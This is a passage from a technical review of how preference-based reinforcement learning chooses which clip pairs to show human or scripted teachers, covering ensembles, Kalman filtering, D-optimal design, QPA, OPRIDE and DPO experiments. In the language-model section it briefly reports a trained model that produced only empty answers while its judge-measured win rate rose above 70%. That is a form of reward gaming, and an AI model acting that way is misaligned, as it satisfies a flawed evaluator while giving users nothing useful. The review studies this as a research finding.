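so the same variance counts for more when the average prediction is near 0 or 1. For example, predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have a standard deviation of 0.082 and mutual information of 0.013. Predictions of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.17 have a smaller standard deviation, 0.071, but mutual information of 0.036. In the second case the teacher will probably give the expected answer, but the unexpected one would strongly favour the third network.

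*UBP2* (2026) adds the average prediction to the standard deviation, which gives 0.5 for pair A and 0.827 for pair B. If all three networks predict 0.99, the pair scores 0.99 and outranks pair B, even though the answer is almost certain. Showing the two clips in the opposite order reduces the score to 0.01.

### Better estimates of uncertainty

Three networks give a very noisy measure of disagreement. Suppose the predictions for some pair would have a standard deviation of 0.2 if the network were retrained with many random seeds. If the predictions are roughly normally distributed, three networks will usually show a standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.38. With 100 networks, the range narrows to 0.17–0.23. Keeping only the top 10% of pairs makes the problem worse, because the selection favours pairs whose measured disagreement happens to be too high.

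Training 100 networks after every session takes a lot of computation. The Bayesian alternative is to train one network and estimate a probability distribution over its weights, from which the program can draw as many networks as it needs. This distribution is hard to estimate because there are so many weights. A small reward network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has 5,377 weights, and a table of how they vary together has 29 million entries.

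Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the problem to 200 numbers. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network on eight labels and saves 200 snapshots of its weights along the way. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in which the weights moved. From then on, the weights can only change along these directions:

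$$\theta = \mathbf{A}z + \theta_*$$

where $\theta_*$ is the last snapshot, the columns of $\mathbf{A}$ are the 200 directions, and $z$ says how far to move along each one. The table for $z$ has only 40,000 entries.

An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, then updates a Gaussian distribution over $z$ after every label. In this case, the "object" is the set of weights and each label is a measurement. If $z$ were a single number with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$, the update would be

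$$K = \frac{\Sigma H}{H^2\Sigma + V}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y - \hat p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - K H \Sigma$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted preference, $y$ is 1 or 0 depending on the answer, $H$ is the slope of the prediction with respect to $z$, and $V$ is the variance of the noise in the answers.

If $\mu = 0$, $\Sigma = V = 0.07$ (the paper's starting variances) and the two segments' total rewards differ by $2z$, the network predicts 0.5, the slope $H$ is $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, and the gain $K$ is 0.4. If the teacher then prefers the first segment, the mean moves to $0.4 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.2$, the variance drops to 0.056, and the prediction for this pair rises to 0.60. When the network is almost certain of the answer, $H$ is close to zero, so even a surprising label hardly moves the mean. This protects against mistaken labels but also makes an overconfident network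 slow to correct.

To choose the next query, the program draws 100 values of $z$, turns each into a reward network, and computes the mutual information for each candidate pair. It never retrains on old labels, because the Gaussian already summarises them.

Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 sets of recorded behaviour, including walking robots, a hand twirling a pen and a ball in a maze. Each run used 60 queries, which a scripted teacher answered with some errors. They then measured how well the learned reward predicted preferences on 3,000 other pairs. PreferenceEKF predicted these preferences significantly better than an ensemble of five networks and ran about five times as fast. It predicted them about as well as a much slower method that samples the weights of the last layer.

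The ensemble's size explains part of its disadvantage. In a smaller test with three seeds, the average log-likelihood was −0.52 with five networks and −0.31 with 100. PreferenceEKF scored −0.22 with five samples and −0.26 with 100. A score of −0.52 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.60 for the correct answer, and −0.22 to 0.80. PreferenceEKF therefore does well even with few samples, so its advantage doesn't come only from being able to draw more of them.

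However, when Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards from each of the five methods they compared, the returns were similar. Kalman filtering made reward learning faster and more accurate, but with no demonstrated gain in behaviour. The filter is also sensitive to its noise settings, and none of the methods predicted preferences well when the labels came from a crowd of human annotators. A single Gaussian can't represent several people with different preferences. The agent never acted during reward learning, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter works when it keeps receiving new behaviour.

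The *Laplace approximation* is another way to get a Gaussian from one network. After training, it measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the final weights. The flatter the loss, the wider the range of weights that fit the labels about equally well. The covariance of the weights is $H^{-1}$, where $H$ now stands for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) computes $H$ for the last layer only. With 512 weights in that layer, the matrix has about 262,000 entries.

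They combine this with *dueling Thompson sampling*, which is designed to find the best option rather than learn the whole reward function. The program draws one set of weights from the Gaussian and picks the candidate with the highest reward under those weights. It then picks a rival using a weighted sum of two scores, one favouring strong candidates and the other favouring candidates whose chance of winning is most uncertain. In reinforcement learning, this could avoid using labels on different ways of falling over, since a clip of a fall would rarely be the best candidate.

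Cercola and colleagues did not test the method on control tasks. On a two-dimensional Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem whose minimum lies in a long curved valley, the method's final error was 44% lower than that of preference-based Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process. On the ten-dimensional version, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the new method used its full budget of 4,000. Weighting the two competing scores equally worked best in two dimensions.

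They also trained a reward model built on a language model with 70 million parameters, using another reward model in place of a human annotator. With 1,400 labels, equal weighting gave 59.7% accuracy on new pairs, against 56.1% for randomly chosen pairs, averaged over three runs. In a single run with 3,500 labels, the best version, which gave no weight to uncertainty when choosing the rival, reached 63.5%, against 54.9% for random choice. The random baseline did worse with more labels, which is a little suspicious, so the larger gap may partly reflect chance.

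None of these experiments compares the last-layer Laplace method with an ensemble. Zhou and Biyik tested a Laplace approximation over the whole reward network, and it performed much worse than their Kalman filter. The two Laplace methods differ too much to predict from that result how the last-layer method would perform on a robot.

### Near-duplicates in one session

The program scores each pair separately, so two nearly identical pairs get nearly identical scores, and it may select both. Segments that start one step apart share 49 of their 50 steps. Some overlap is inevitable in PEBBLE's first session, because the 140 queries contain 14,000 steps of behaviour but the buffer holds only the 10,000 steps from exploration. Across the 1,400 candidate pairs, each stored step appears in 14 segments on average.

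Retraining after every answer would solve the problem, because the first answer would lower the second pair's score. But the teacher would have to wait each time, so most systems choose a varied batch of pairs instead.

*Coverage* sampling, as Lee and colleagues implement it in B-Pref, does not use the reward networks. It joins the states of both segments into one list of numbers, measures the distance between lists, and builds the batch greedily so that every candidate is close to some chosen pair. If a state has 24 numbers, the list for two 50-step segments has 2,400. Lee and colleagues found that this slowed query selection, and they point out that swapping the two segments changes the list even though the query is the same. A batch chosen this way is varied, but it may include many pairs whose answers the networks can already predict.

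*Hybrid* sampling applies the two criteria in turn. The program first shortlists pairs by disagreement or entropy, then uses coverage to choose a varied batch from the shortlist. The length of the shortlist determines how much each criterion matters. Coverage has little effect if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the batch, and the uncertainty score has little effect if the shortlist includes almost every candidate.

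*D-optimal design*, a method from the statistics of experiments, handles uncertainty and variety in one formula. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use it for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and height. For each pair, let $x$ be the difference between the two clips' feature totals. The program keeps a matrix

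$$\mathbf{V} = \lambda \mathbf{I} + \sum x x^\top$$

summed over the pairs chosen so far, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. The determinant of $\mathbf{V}$ grows as the uncertainty about the weights shrinks, and adding a pair raises its logarithm by $\ln(1 + x^\top \mathbf{V}^{-1} x)$.

Take $\lambda = 1$ and three candidates. In two of them, the clips differ by 2 in speed and have the same height, so $x = (2, 0)$. In the third they differ by 1.5 in height, so $x = (0, 1.5)$. The gains are as follows:

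| Candidate | Gain at the start | Gain after choosing a speed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Speed pair | 1.61 | 0.59 |
| Height pair | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The greedy method recalculates after every choice, so it picks one pair of each kind, whereas ranking the pairs only once would select both speed pairs. It can do this before the teacher labels any pairs, because $\mathbf{V}$ depends on the clips and not on the labels.

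Finding the best possible batch is a hard combinatorial problem, but these diminishing returns guarantee that the greedy batch achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in the logarithm. The program stops early if the chosen pairs give the same determinant as asking about every pair once.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a bound on the *regret*, which is how far the agent's policies fall short of the best one, added up over $T$ rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it grows no faster than

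$$\sqrt{\kappa\, d^3\, T \ln^3(dT/\delta)}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Ignoring the logarithm, the average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples, and doubling the number of features multiplies the bound by 2.8. The constant $\kappa$ reflects how little a comparison teaches when one clip is clearly better. If the total rewards can differ by at most 5, $\kappa$ is about 150, which multiplies the bound by 12.

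The proof assumes that the reward is linear in features known in advance, that the teacher's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and that a reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it is given. PEBBLE doesn't meet these assumptions, because its reward network learns its own features as it trains.

The theorem doesn't guarantee fewer labels, either. In the worst case, any algorithm with regret of this order needs a number of queries proportional to $T$. The evidence that D-optimal design reduces the number of labels comes from an experiment on one easy task, balancing a pole on a cart, with synthetic labels and ten runs. D-optimal design achieved the highest performance with significantly fewer queries than the versions without it, which used at most 150.

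Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design measures the wrong thing because it considers how uncertain the reward difference is but not whether the preference is already clear. Suppose the difference is between 1 and 5 for one pair and between −0.3 and 0.7 for another. The first interval is four times as wide, but it is entirely positive, so it is already clear which clip is better. Zhao and Jun therefore divide the uncertainty by the size of the difference, which favours the second pair. They report that this needs fewer labels than existing methods on language-model preference data.

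Their goal is to predict the preferred option in every pair, but a reinforcement learning agent adds up rewards, so it needs their sizes as well as their order. For example, whether walking earns 1 or 5 more reward than standing could determine whether it is worth risking a fall. Favouring near-ties also means asking about more pairs that a person can't tell apart.

### How many queries to ask at a time

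The program also has to divide the query budget between sessions. Christiano and colleagues reduced the number of queries per training step over time, roughly halving it each time the total number of steps doubled.

In the B-Pref comparison, neither decreasing nor increasing the session size gave a big gain over PEBBLE's equal-sized sessions on most tasks. Lee and colleagues describe the decreasing and increasing schedules as roughly proportional to $T/(t+T)$ and $(T+t)/T$ respectively, where $t$ is the current time step and $T$ is the episode length.

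With 1,000-step episodes and sessions every 20,000 steps from step 10,000, the decreasing formula would put 45% of the labels in the first of ten sessions. Lee and colleagues report that their decreasing schedule raised the first session's share only from 10% to 20%, so the schedules they tested must have varied less than these formulas imply. Their result therefore doesn't rule out an effect from collecting nearly half the labels at the start.

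They suggest that adapting the schedule during training might work better. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' algorithm does this by starting a session only when the determinant has grown by a set factor (2 in their experiments). Until then, it collects pairs without asking about any of them.

Sessions are therefore frequent at first and become rarer. In the example with speed and height, one speed pair multiplies the determinant by 5, which is enough to start a session. After 100 speed pairs, doubling the determinant would take about 100 more, but a single pair that differed in height would more than triple it.

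## When chosen queries beat random ones

Scoring candidate pairs takes computation, and most scoring methods need an ensemble of reward networks. Scoring is worthwhile only if it saves labels compared with querying random pairs, and the evidence is mixed. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019) reviews the first results with deep networks, from Christiano and colleagues. Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement improved some tasks, made no significant difference on others, and sometimes made the agent worse.

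Ibarz and colleagues tried the same ensemble method on Atari games. It did no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates, so they went back to random clips. They give no figures for the comparison.

In robotics, whether chosen queries beat random ones depends on the task. The PEBBLE paper reports gains from uncertainty-based selection on the Quadruped and on harder manipulation tasks, but none on the Walker or the Cheetah. Hejna and Sadigh found that disagreement-based selection helped on Drawer Open and made no difference on some of their other tasks. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared several selection schemes on the Quadruped, with ten runs each. Disagreement and entropy gave the highest returns, while coverage did no better than random choice.

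Entropy did well there even though it doesn't distinguish a noisy answer from an unknown reward. One likely reason is that most scripted teachers answer without noise, so an unpredictable answer usually means the reward network hasn't learned the reward well enough.

Lee and colleagues also counted ties, using a teacher that answered "equal" when the two clips had similar true rewards. Disagreement and entropy produced more ties than the other schemes but still led to higher returns. A tie can be informative if the network expected a clear preference. If the network gives one clip a 0.9 probability of being preferred, the slope of the loss is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ when the teacher answers "equal", but only −0.1 when the teacher prefers that clip.

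### Behaviour the agent has left behind

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest a reason why clever selection so often gains little in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. With an off-policy agent, queries come from the replay buffer, where many clips show behaviour the policy has since abandoned. Labels on these clips may make the reward network more accurate overall, but they do little to help the agent, which no longer visits those states. Selecting by disagreement may even favour such clips, because the networks have seen few labels on behaviour the agent tried once and dropped.

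The example is a point that moves around a square, by at most 1 unit along each axis per step. It has to get from (1, 1) to (10, 10), which takes nine steps by the direct route. The scripted teacher's hidden reward is minus the distance to the goal. The teacher gives only eight labels, one per session, on clips of five steps.

Hu and colleagues trained PEBBLE on this task with random queries, with queries chosen by disagreement, and with queries drawn from the agent's latest behaviour. Most clips chosen at random or by disagreement lay outside the area that the current policy visited. The agent whose queries came from its latest behaviour learned much better. Its learned reward didn't match the true one, but it penalised detours more strictly, which made it more useful for finding the direct route.

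The same pattern appeared on Walker walking, Walker running and Cheetah running. The current policy assigned a low likelihood to the actions in the clips that PEBBLE chose by disagreement. Drawing the queries from recent behaviour raised that likelihood and improved the agent's performance considerably.

They also give a bound that shows why errors in unvisited states matter less. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the states and actions that the policy visits, and the critic adds an error of at most $\alpha$ there. Then

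$$\lVert Q^\pi_r - \hat Q \rVert \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where $Q^\pi_r$ is the policy's true value, $\hat Q$ is the critic's estimate, and the norm averages the error over the same visits. With a discount of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.02 can produce a value error of 2. Reward errors elsewhere don't appear in the bound at all. But the bound only covers how well the critic judges the *current* policy. To improve, the agent also needs to know the value of actions it rarely takes.

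Misalignment can't explain all the disappointing results, either. Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy methods avoid the problem because their queries already come from current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy methods, and choosing queries by disagreement still gave them mixed results. Ibarz and colleagues stored old experience for training the policy, but after the first batch they took their queries from the latest training round's trajectories.

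### QPA: random queries from recent behaviour

Hu and colleagues' method, query-policy alignment (QPA), makes three main changes to PEBBLE:

1. It draws random pairs of segments from the ten most recent trajectories.
2. It trains one reward network instead of three, since it no longer needs to measure disagreement.
3. It takes half of each batch for SAC from the same ten trajectories and the other half from the whole replay buffer. After the last label, it goes back to sampling the whole buffer evenly.

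QPA also cuts each labelled pair into many shorter pairs, a technique that a later section covers.

QPA takes both clips in every pair from the latest ten trajectories. The PEBBLE baseline in these experiments draws its candidates from the latest 100 trajectories, so once it has stored 100, only 1% of its random candidate pairs have both clips from the latest ten.

The third change trains the critic more on the behaviour for which the reward network has fresh labels. At step 190,000 of a Control Suite run, for example, the latest ten trajectories contain 10,000 steps. SAC draws half of its 1,024-transition batch from those trajectories and half from all 190,000 steps, so a recent transition is 20 times as likely to appear in a batch as an old one.

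Hu and colleagues added the parts of QPA to PEBBLE one at a time. Queries about recent behaviour improved the final results, and QPA's success depended on combining them with the new replay scheme. The replay scheme alone helped slightly on some tasks. Cutting up the labelled pairs helped on most tasks. In a separate test, returning to ordinary replay made QPA worse, while taking 80% of each batch from recent behaviour worked about as well as taking 50%.

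QPA restricts PEBBLE's queries to recent trajectories and also picks pairs at random instead of by disagreement. None of the experiments applies disagreement to the ten latest trajectories alone, so they don't show whether a good selection score would still help when all the candidates are recent.

A test of buffer size gives cleaner evidence that recency matters. QPA lost its advantage on Quadruped running when it drew random pairs from the latest 50 trajectories instead of the latest ten. Using only five didn't always help, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the clips become too similar. The 100 queries in a Quadruped session contain 10,000 steps, but five trajectories contain only 5,000, so each step would appear in two clips on average.

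Labels on recent behaviour can produce a reward that is easier to learn from than the true one. When the teacher kept answering queries throughout training, QPA often learned faster than SAC trained on the true reward, and it reached a higher score on Quadruped running. Hu and colleagues think the learned reward may contain information about longer-term progress.

### What recent behaviour may miss

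A method that only queries recent behaviour may never learn that something the agent did earlier was better. Suppose a Walker agent once ran well for 200 steps, but the reward network scored those steps low because it had no labels for similar behaviour, and the agent then settled into a shuffle. QPA would query only the shuffling, and the running would stay in the replay buffer with a low reward.

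Hu and colleagues reply that searching the whole buffer finds such clips only by chance. In the Walker example, if the buffer holds 100,000 steps, about 0.25% of 50-step clips include any of the good running, so a session of ten random pairs has roughly a 5% chance of showing the teacher one of them.

A direct test of the trade-off had QPA draw 20% or 50% of its queries from the whole buffer and the rest from recent behaviour. Performance on the locomotion tasks fell, so labelling older behaviour hurt more than it helped.

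The QPA paper also argues that exploring the environment is separate from exploring the stored clips. SAC's entropy bonus makes the agent try new actions, so new behaviour keeps entering the recent trajectories. QPA did worse without the bonus.

This answers only part of the objection. Removing the bonus would probably hurt SAC with any source of queries, so the result shows that QPA needs exploration but not that SAC explores enough. The test with 20% and 50% also picked the older clips at random. Choosing old clips that some of the reward networks rate highly would be more likely to find the forgotten running.

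The right amount of recent behaviour also depends on the task. In Meta-World, Hu and colleagues used 30 trajectories for Drawer Open and Door Unlock and 60 for Door Open. On the Control Suite tasks, the agent can usually improve its current movement gradually, which suits a method that gives local guidance. A task where the agent has to abandon its current approach would be a harder test.

### Choosing from fixed recordings

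When all the behaviour comes from fixed recordings, there is no current policy to guide query selection. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also argue that labels are wasted on improving the reward in irrelevant places, but they address this with a better score, which favours queries that affect which policy is best.

Their program trains several reward functions on the labels so far and learns a value function from each. A value function estimates the return that will follow from a state. For two value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$, the score of a pair of clips $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ is

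$$\left|\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\right|$$

The program asks about the pair with the highest score, then updates the reward and value functions before choosing the next one.

In the earlier example, walking is worth 900 or 600 and hopping is worth 700 either way, so the score for comparing them is $|300 - 0| = 300$. Two ways of falling over might be worth 50 and 20 under one value function and 20 and 50 under the other, for a score of $|30 - (-30)| = 60$. The program therefore selects the comparison of walking and hopping. If these values were predicted reward totals, disagreement between the predicted preferences would hardly distinguish the two queries. A difference of 30 already makes a predicted preference almost certain, so for each query one prediction would be close to 0 and the other close to 1.

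Yang and colleagues allowed only ten queries per task. The method also plans less far ahead where the value functions disagree, to avoid trusting an overestimated reward. In the comparison below, all three versions include this feature and differ only in how they choose queries. The figures are normalised scores on Meta-World:

| Task | Random | Disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
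| Button press (wall) | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Door close | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Faucet close | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Peg insertion | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reach | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Choosing queries by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random on four of the seven tasks. OPRIDE did best on all seven, although about two thirds of its total gain over random choice came from peg insertion and sweeping.

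In another of their tests, the same learning algorithm scored 29.0 on Sweep with a reward of zero everywhere, because it stays close to the recorded behaviour whatever the reward. Ten random labels gave 28.7, so they did not help, and the agent did worse with ten labels chosen by disagreement than with zero reward.

An older method, information-directed reward learning, also chooses queries for what they reveal about the best policy. On ten Meta-World tasks, its scores average 57, compared with 30 for a method that uses disagreement and 67 for OPRIDE (although the paper reports OPRIDE's average as 65.3). The methods differ in more than their queries, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the table, but it suggests that the advantage comes from choosing queries that are informative about the best policy and not only from OPRIDE's formula.

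Good query selection could also improve greatly on random choice with these recordings, because only 5% of the data came from noisy versions of a scripted policy. If no other data shows the task done well, a random pair has a 9.75% chance of including any that does, and ten random pairs have a 36% chance of including none.

### Evidence from language models

Language models provide a different test, because the current model can write as many new answers as the program needs. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested selection with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO trains the language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward network. The model itself defines the reward of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

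$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before DPO, and $\beta$ is a constant. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two rewards into a predicted preference. In the online version, the answers come from the current model, much as QPA's clips come from recent behaviour.

The selection method first keeps the prompts for which the model's answers have the highest entropy. From the answers to these prompts, it selects the pairs with the largest difference in reward. The random baseline used the same number of labels.

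Oh and colleagues trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. They ran each condition with three random seeds, for 625 training steps per run. They used automated judges to label the data, and also measured the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

Across the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 and selection in 10. With judges from the GPT-5 family, random choice won all six:

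| Task and model | Judge | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

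Selection was also slow. One round of choosing queries and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random choice.

A high win rate doesn't always mean a better model, so Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on standard benchmarks. In one run with a weaker judge, the model ended up giving only empty answers while its win rate rose above 70%. Query selection sometimes seemed to prevent such failures. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with two of the weaker judges, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 10 and 12 percentage points with random queries, but by almost nothing with selected ones.

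They conclude that selection may make training more stable in fragile cases, but their results include a counterexample. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on general instructions with one of the same judges, it lost 9 points on average with selection and gained 1 with random choice. The spread suggests that one of the three runs collapsed, and three runs are too few to show which method collapses less often.

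The study tests only one selection method, which is questionable because it chooses the pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward, where the model's predictions are already confident. A difference of 3 gives a predicted probability of 0.953. If the judge agrees, the slope of the loss is only −0.047, compared with −0.5 for a pair with equal predicted rewards. The method therefore gains a lot from a label only when the judge disagrees with the model's prediction.

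Zhao and Jun's method favours pairs of answers whose order is unclear. They report more accurate reward models than existing methods produce, and better results when the reward model picks the best of several answers. Their program chooses from a fixed set of answer pairs, so labels don't become less useful because the model has changed. Both results also measure the reward model fairly directly, and the reward model is what the queries improve.

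But predicting every pair correctly takes many labels. The error in an estimated reward difference shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, and it has to become smaller than the difference. A pair with a difference of 0.1 therefore needs about 100 times as many labels as one with a difference of 1. Most of the labels go to pairs for which choosing the wrong answer would lose little reward.

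These studies suggest that choosing queries can reduce the number of labels needed to train an accurate reward model for a fixed set of answers, but they don't show a similar reduction when a policy keeps producing new answers and learning from them.

### Where selection has paid

Clarke asked why query selection helps on some tasks and not on others. The first test was balancing a pole on a cart, with a scripted teacher and an ensemble of five reward networks. None of the four selection methods (disagreement, mutual information, entropy and volume removal) beat random choice over 20 runs, even after Clarke retrained the reward networks from scratch and chose one query at a time.

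The mutual information scores did help when Clarke filled half of the candidate pool with copies of one pair. Random choice then needed many more labels, while choosing by mutual information was barely affected. Otherwise, the task seems too easy for the scores to help. About 30 labels are enough to solve it, and experience with image classifiers suggests that uncertainty estimates are poor until there are about 50.

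Clarke then used a 4×4 grid with a goal square and a lava square. When the agent moves at random, only about 1% of clips have a positive reward and 4% a negative one. Choosing queries by disagreement or mutual information took fewer labels than choosing them at random, although there were only three runs. Volume removal did much worse than disagreement, probably because it gives the highest score to pairs that the network correctly predicts are ties. About 90% of random pairs are ties, since both clips have zero reward.

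Selection helps here because the program considers more pairs than it shows the teacher. About 2% of random pairs include a clip that reaches the goal, so ten random queries have an 18% chance of showing the teacher one. Clarke's program draws ten candidates for every query, so over ten queries its 100 candidates have an 87% chance of including such a pair, which a good score can pick out. If only one clip in 100,000 reached the goal, the 100 candidates would almost never include one to select.

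Query selection has therefore helped most when random labels are not enough to learn the task quickly, and when informative clips are rare but still present among the candidates. Much of the robotics evidence fits this pattern. Selection improved PEBBLE's results on Quadruped but not on the easier Walker and Cheetah. In the OPRIDE experiments, random queries already scored above 75 on Reach and Button Press, where better selection added less than 5 points, compared with 14 to 65 points on the other five tasks. In early results from Wilson and colleagues, careful selection also helped much more on the car task than on the two-link robot, which needed few labels.

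Batch size matters too. On both of Clarke's tasks, choosing queries by mutual information worked less well in batches of ten than one at a time, probably because the batches contained near-duplicates. PEBBLE chooses up to 140 queries at a time. In B-Pref's Quadruped test, no scheme that selected for variety, the obvious remedy, beat ranking by uncertainty alone.

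## Asking questions that people can answer

A query can score highly for uncertainty even if people can't answer it. Once the reward networks can rank clearly different clips, they disagree mainly about clips with similar predicted totals, which often show almost the same movement. Hejna and Sadigh found that pairs chosen by disagreement often looked identical to people, who can't reliably compare two arm movements that differ slightly in a few joint positions. Most experiments don't reveal this problem because they use a scripted teacher, which labels pairs by their true reward, however small the difference.

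Mistakes quickly make a query less informative. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the person is right with probability $c$, an answer carries $1 - h(c)$ bits, where $h$ is the binary entropy function. This is 1 bit if the person is always right, 0.53 at 90% accuracy, 0.19 at 75% and 0.03 at 60%. At 60% accuracy, more than 30 answers are needed to match the information in one perfect answer. A useful query therefore shows two clips that the person can easily tell apart but that the networks can't yet rank.

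### Human trials of few-shot preference learning

Hejna and Sadigh tested their pre-trained reward networks with a human teacher on four tasks. In Point Mass a point has to move to an unknown position, and in Reacher an arm has to do the same. The other two tasks were Window Close and Door Close from Meta-World. One person, who knew both the method and the test suites, trained two policies with the few-shot method and two with PEBBLE on each task, all four in parallel:

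| Task | Queries per policy | Steps between sessions | Total time for four policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Mass | 36 | 20,000 | 22 minutes |
| Reacher | 48 | 20,000 | 28 minutes |
| Window Close | 64 | 10,000 | 45 minutes |
| Door Close | 100 | 10,000 | 60 minutes |

This works out at about 9 to 11 seconds per query, including time spent waiting for the policies to train.

Hejna and Sadigh made three changes for human teachers. They let people skip difficult queries, although a skipped query still counted towards the budget. They chose the first half of the Meta-World queries at random, instead of only those in the first session. They also doubled the gap between Meta-World sessions to 10,000 steps, so the agent could gather more experience under its latest reward. They made the changes together, so the trials don't show how much each one helped.

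The few-shot method earned higher rewards than PEBBLE on Point Mass and Reacher. Of the two Meta-World tasks, PEBBLE made progress only on Door Close, which has the simple solution described earlier.

Hejna and Sadigh plot the shares of correct, wrong and skipped answers without giving exact figures. An answer counts as correct if it matches the hidden reward. They report that the person skipped few queries and was fairly accurate. On the Meta-World tasks, they report fewer skips and mistakes with the few-shot method than with PEBBLE. Late in the Window Close trial, for example, a few-shot query showed a closed window and an open one, while a PEBBLE query showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. The pre-trained reward had led the few-shot agent to handle objects, which made its clips easier to compare. Some of the method's advantage with people may therefore come from clearer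 questions, a benefit that can't be measured with a scripted teacher.

Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, repeated the Reacher task. The few-shot method beat PEBBLE for all four teachers. Its performance dropped only when a teacher's accuracy fell below 75%, but that threshold is only a rough guide, since it comes from four people on one easy task. None of the four was a novice, and in the PEBBLE trials the teachers were the researchers themselves.

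### Simulating an imperfect teacher

Testing every method on people would be slow, so Lee and colleagues built common human failings into the scripted teacher in B-Pref. Given clips $A$ and $B$, this teacher follows four steps:

1. If the true rewards of both clips add up to less than a threshold, it skips the query.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold, it answers "equal".
3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, choosing $A$ with the probability below.
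4. With probability $\epsilon$, it reverses its answer.

$$P[A \succ B] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(A) - G(B))}}, \qquad G(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip $A$, and $H$ is the clip's length. The rationality constant $\beta$ controls how consistently the teacher picks the better clip. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity it always picks the clip with the higher $G$. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes the teacher give more weight to later steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about two thirds of the total weight.

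The thresholds in steps 1 and 2 rise as the agent improves. Each is a tenth of the total reward the current policy earns, on average, in a clip of that length. If the agent earns a reward of 400 per 1,000-step episode, it earns 20 on average in a 50-step clip, so the threshold is 2.

Lee and colleagues change one setting at a time. The table shows how each teacher would judge two pairs of clips when the threshold is 2:

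| Teacher | Setting | True totals 20 and 15 | True totals 15.5 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $\beta \to \infty$ | Always right | Always right |
| Noisy | $\beta = 1$ | Wrong 0.7% of the time | Wrong 38% of the time |
| Mistaken | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Skips if both totals are below 2 | Always right | Always right |
| Tie-giving | "Equal" if the gap is below 2 | Always right | "Equal" |
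| Short memory | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Depends mostly on the last steps | Depends mostly on the last steps |

PEBBLE and preference PPO both learned fairly well from the perfect, skipping and tie-giving teachers, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. Lee and colleagues put the short-memory teacher in neither group. Softening the labels from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05 is a standard protection against mistakes, but it barely helped PEBBLE on the Walker when 10% of the labels were wrong.

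On the Quadruped, skips and ties worked better than perfect answers. One likely reason is that a perfect teacher states a full preference even between clips that are almost equally good. If the network predicts 0.5 for such a pair, a full preference gives the loss a slope of −0.5, so training pushes the two totals apart, while a tie gives a slope of 0 and doesn't change them. An "equal" button may therefore improve the reward as well as make the teacher's job easier.

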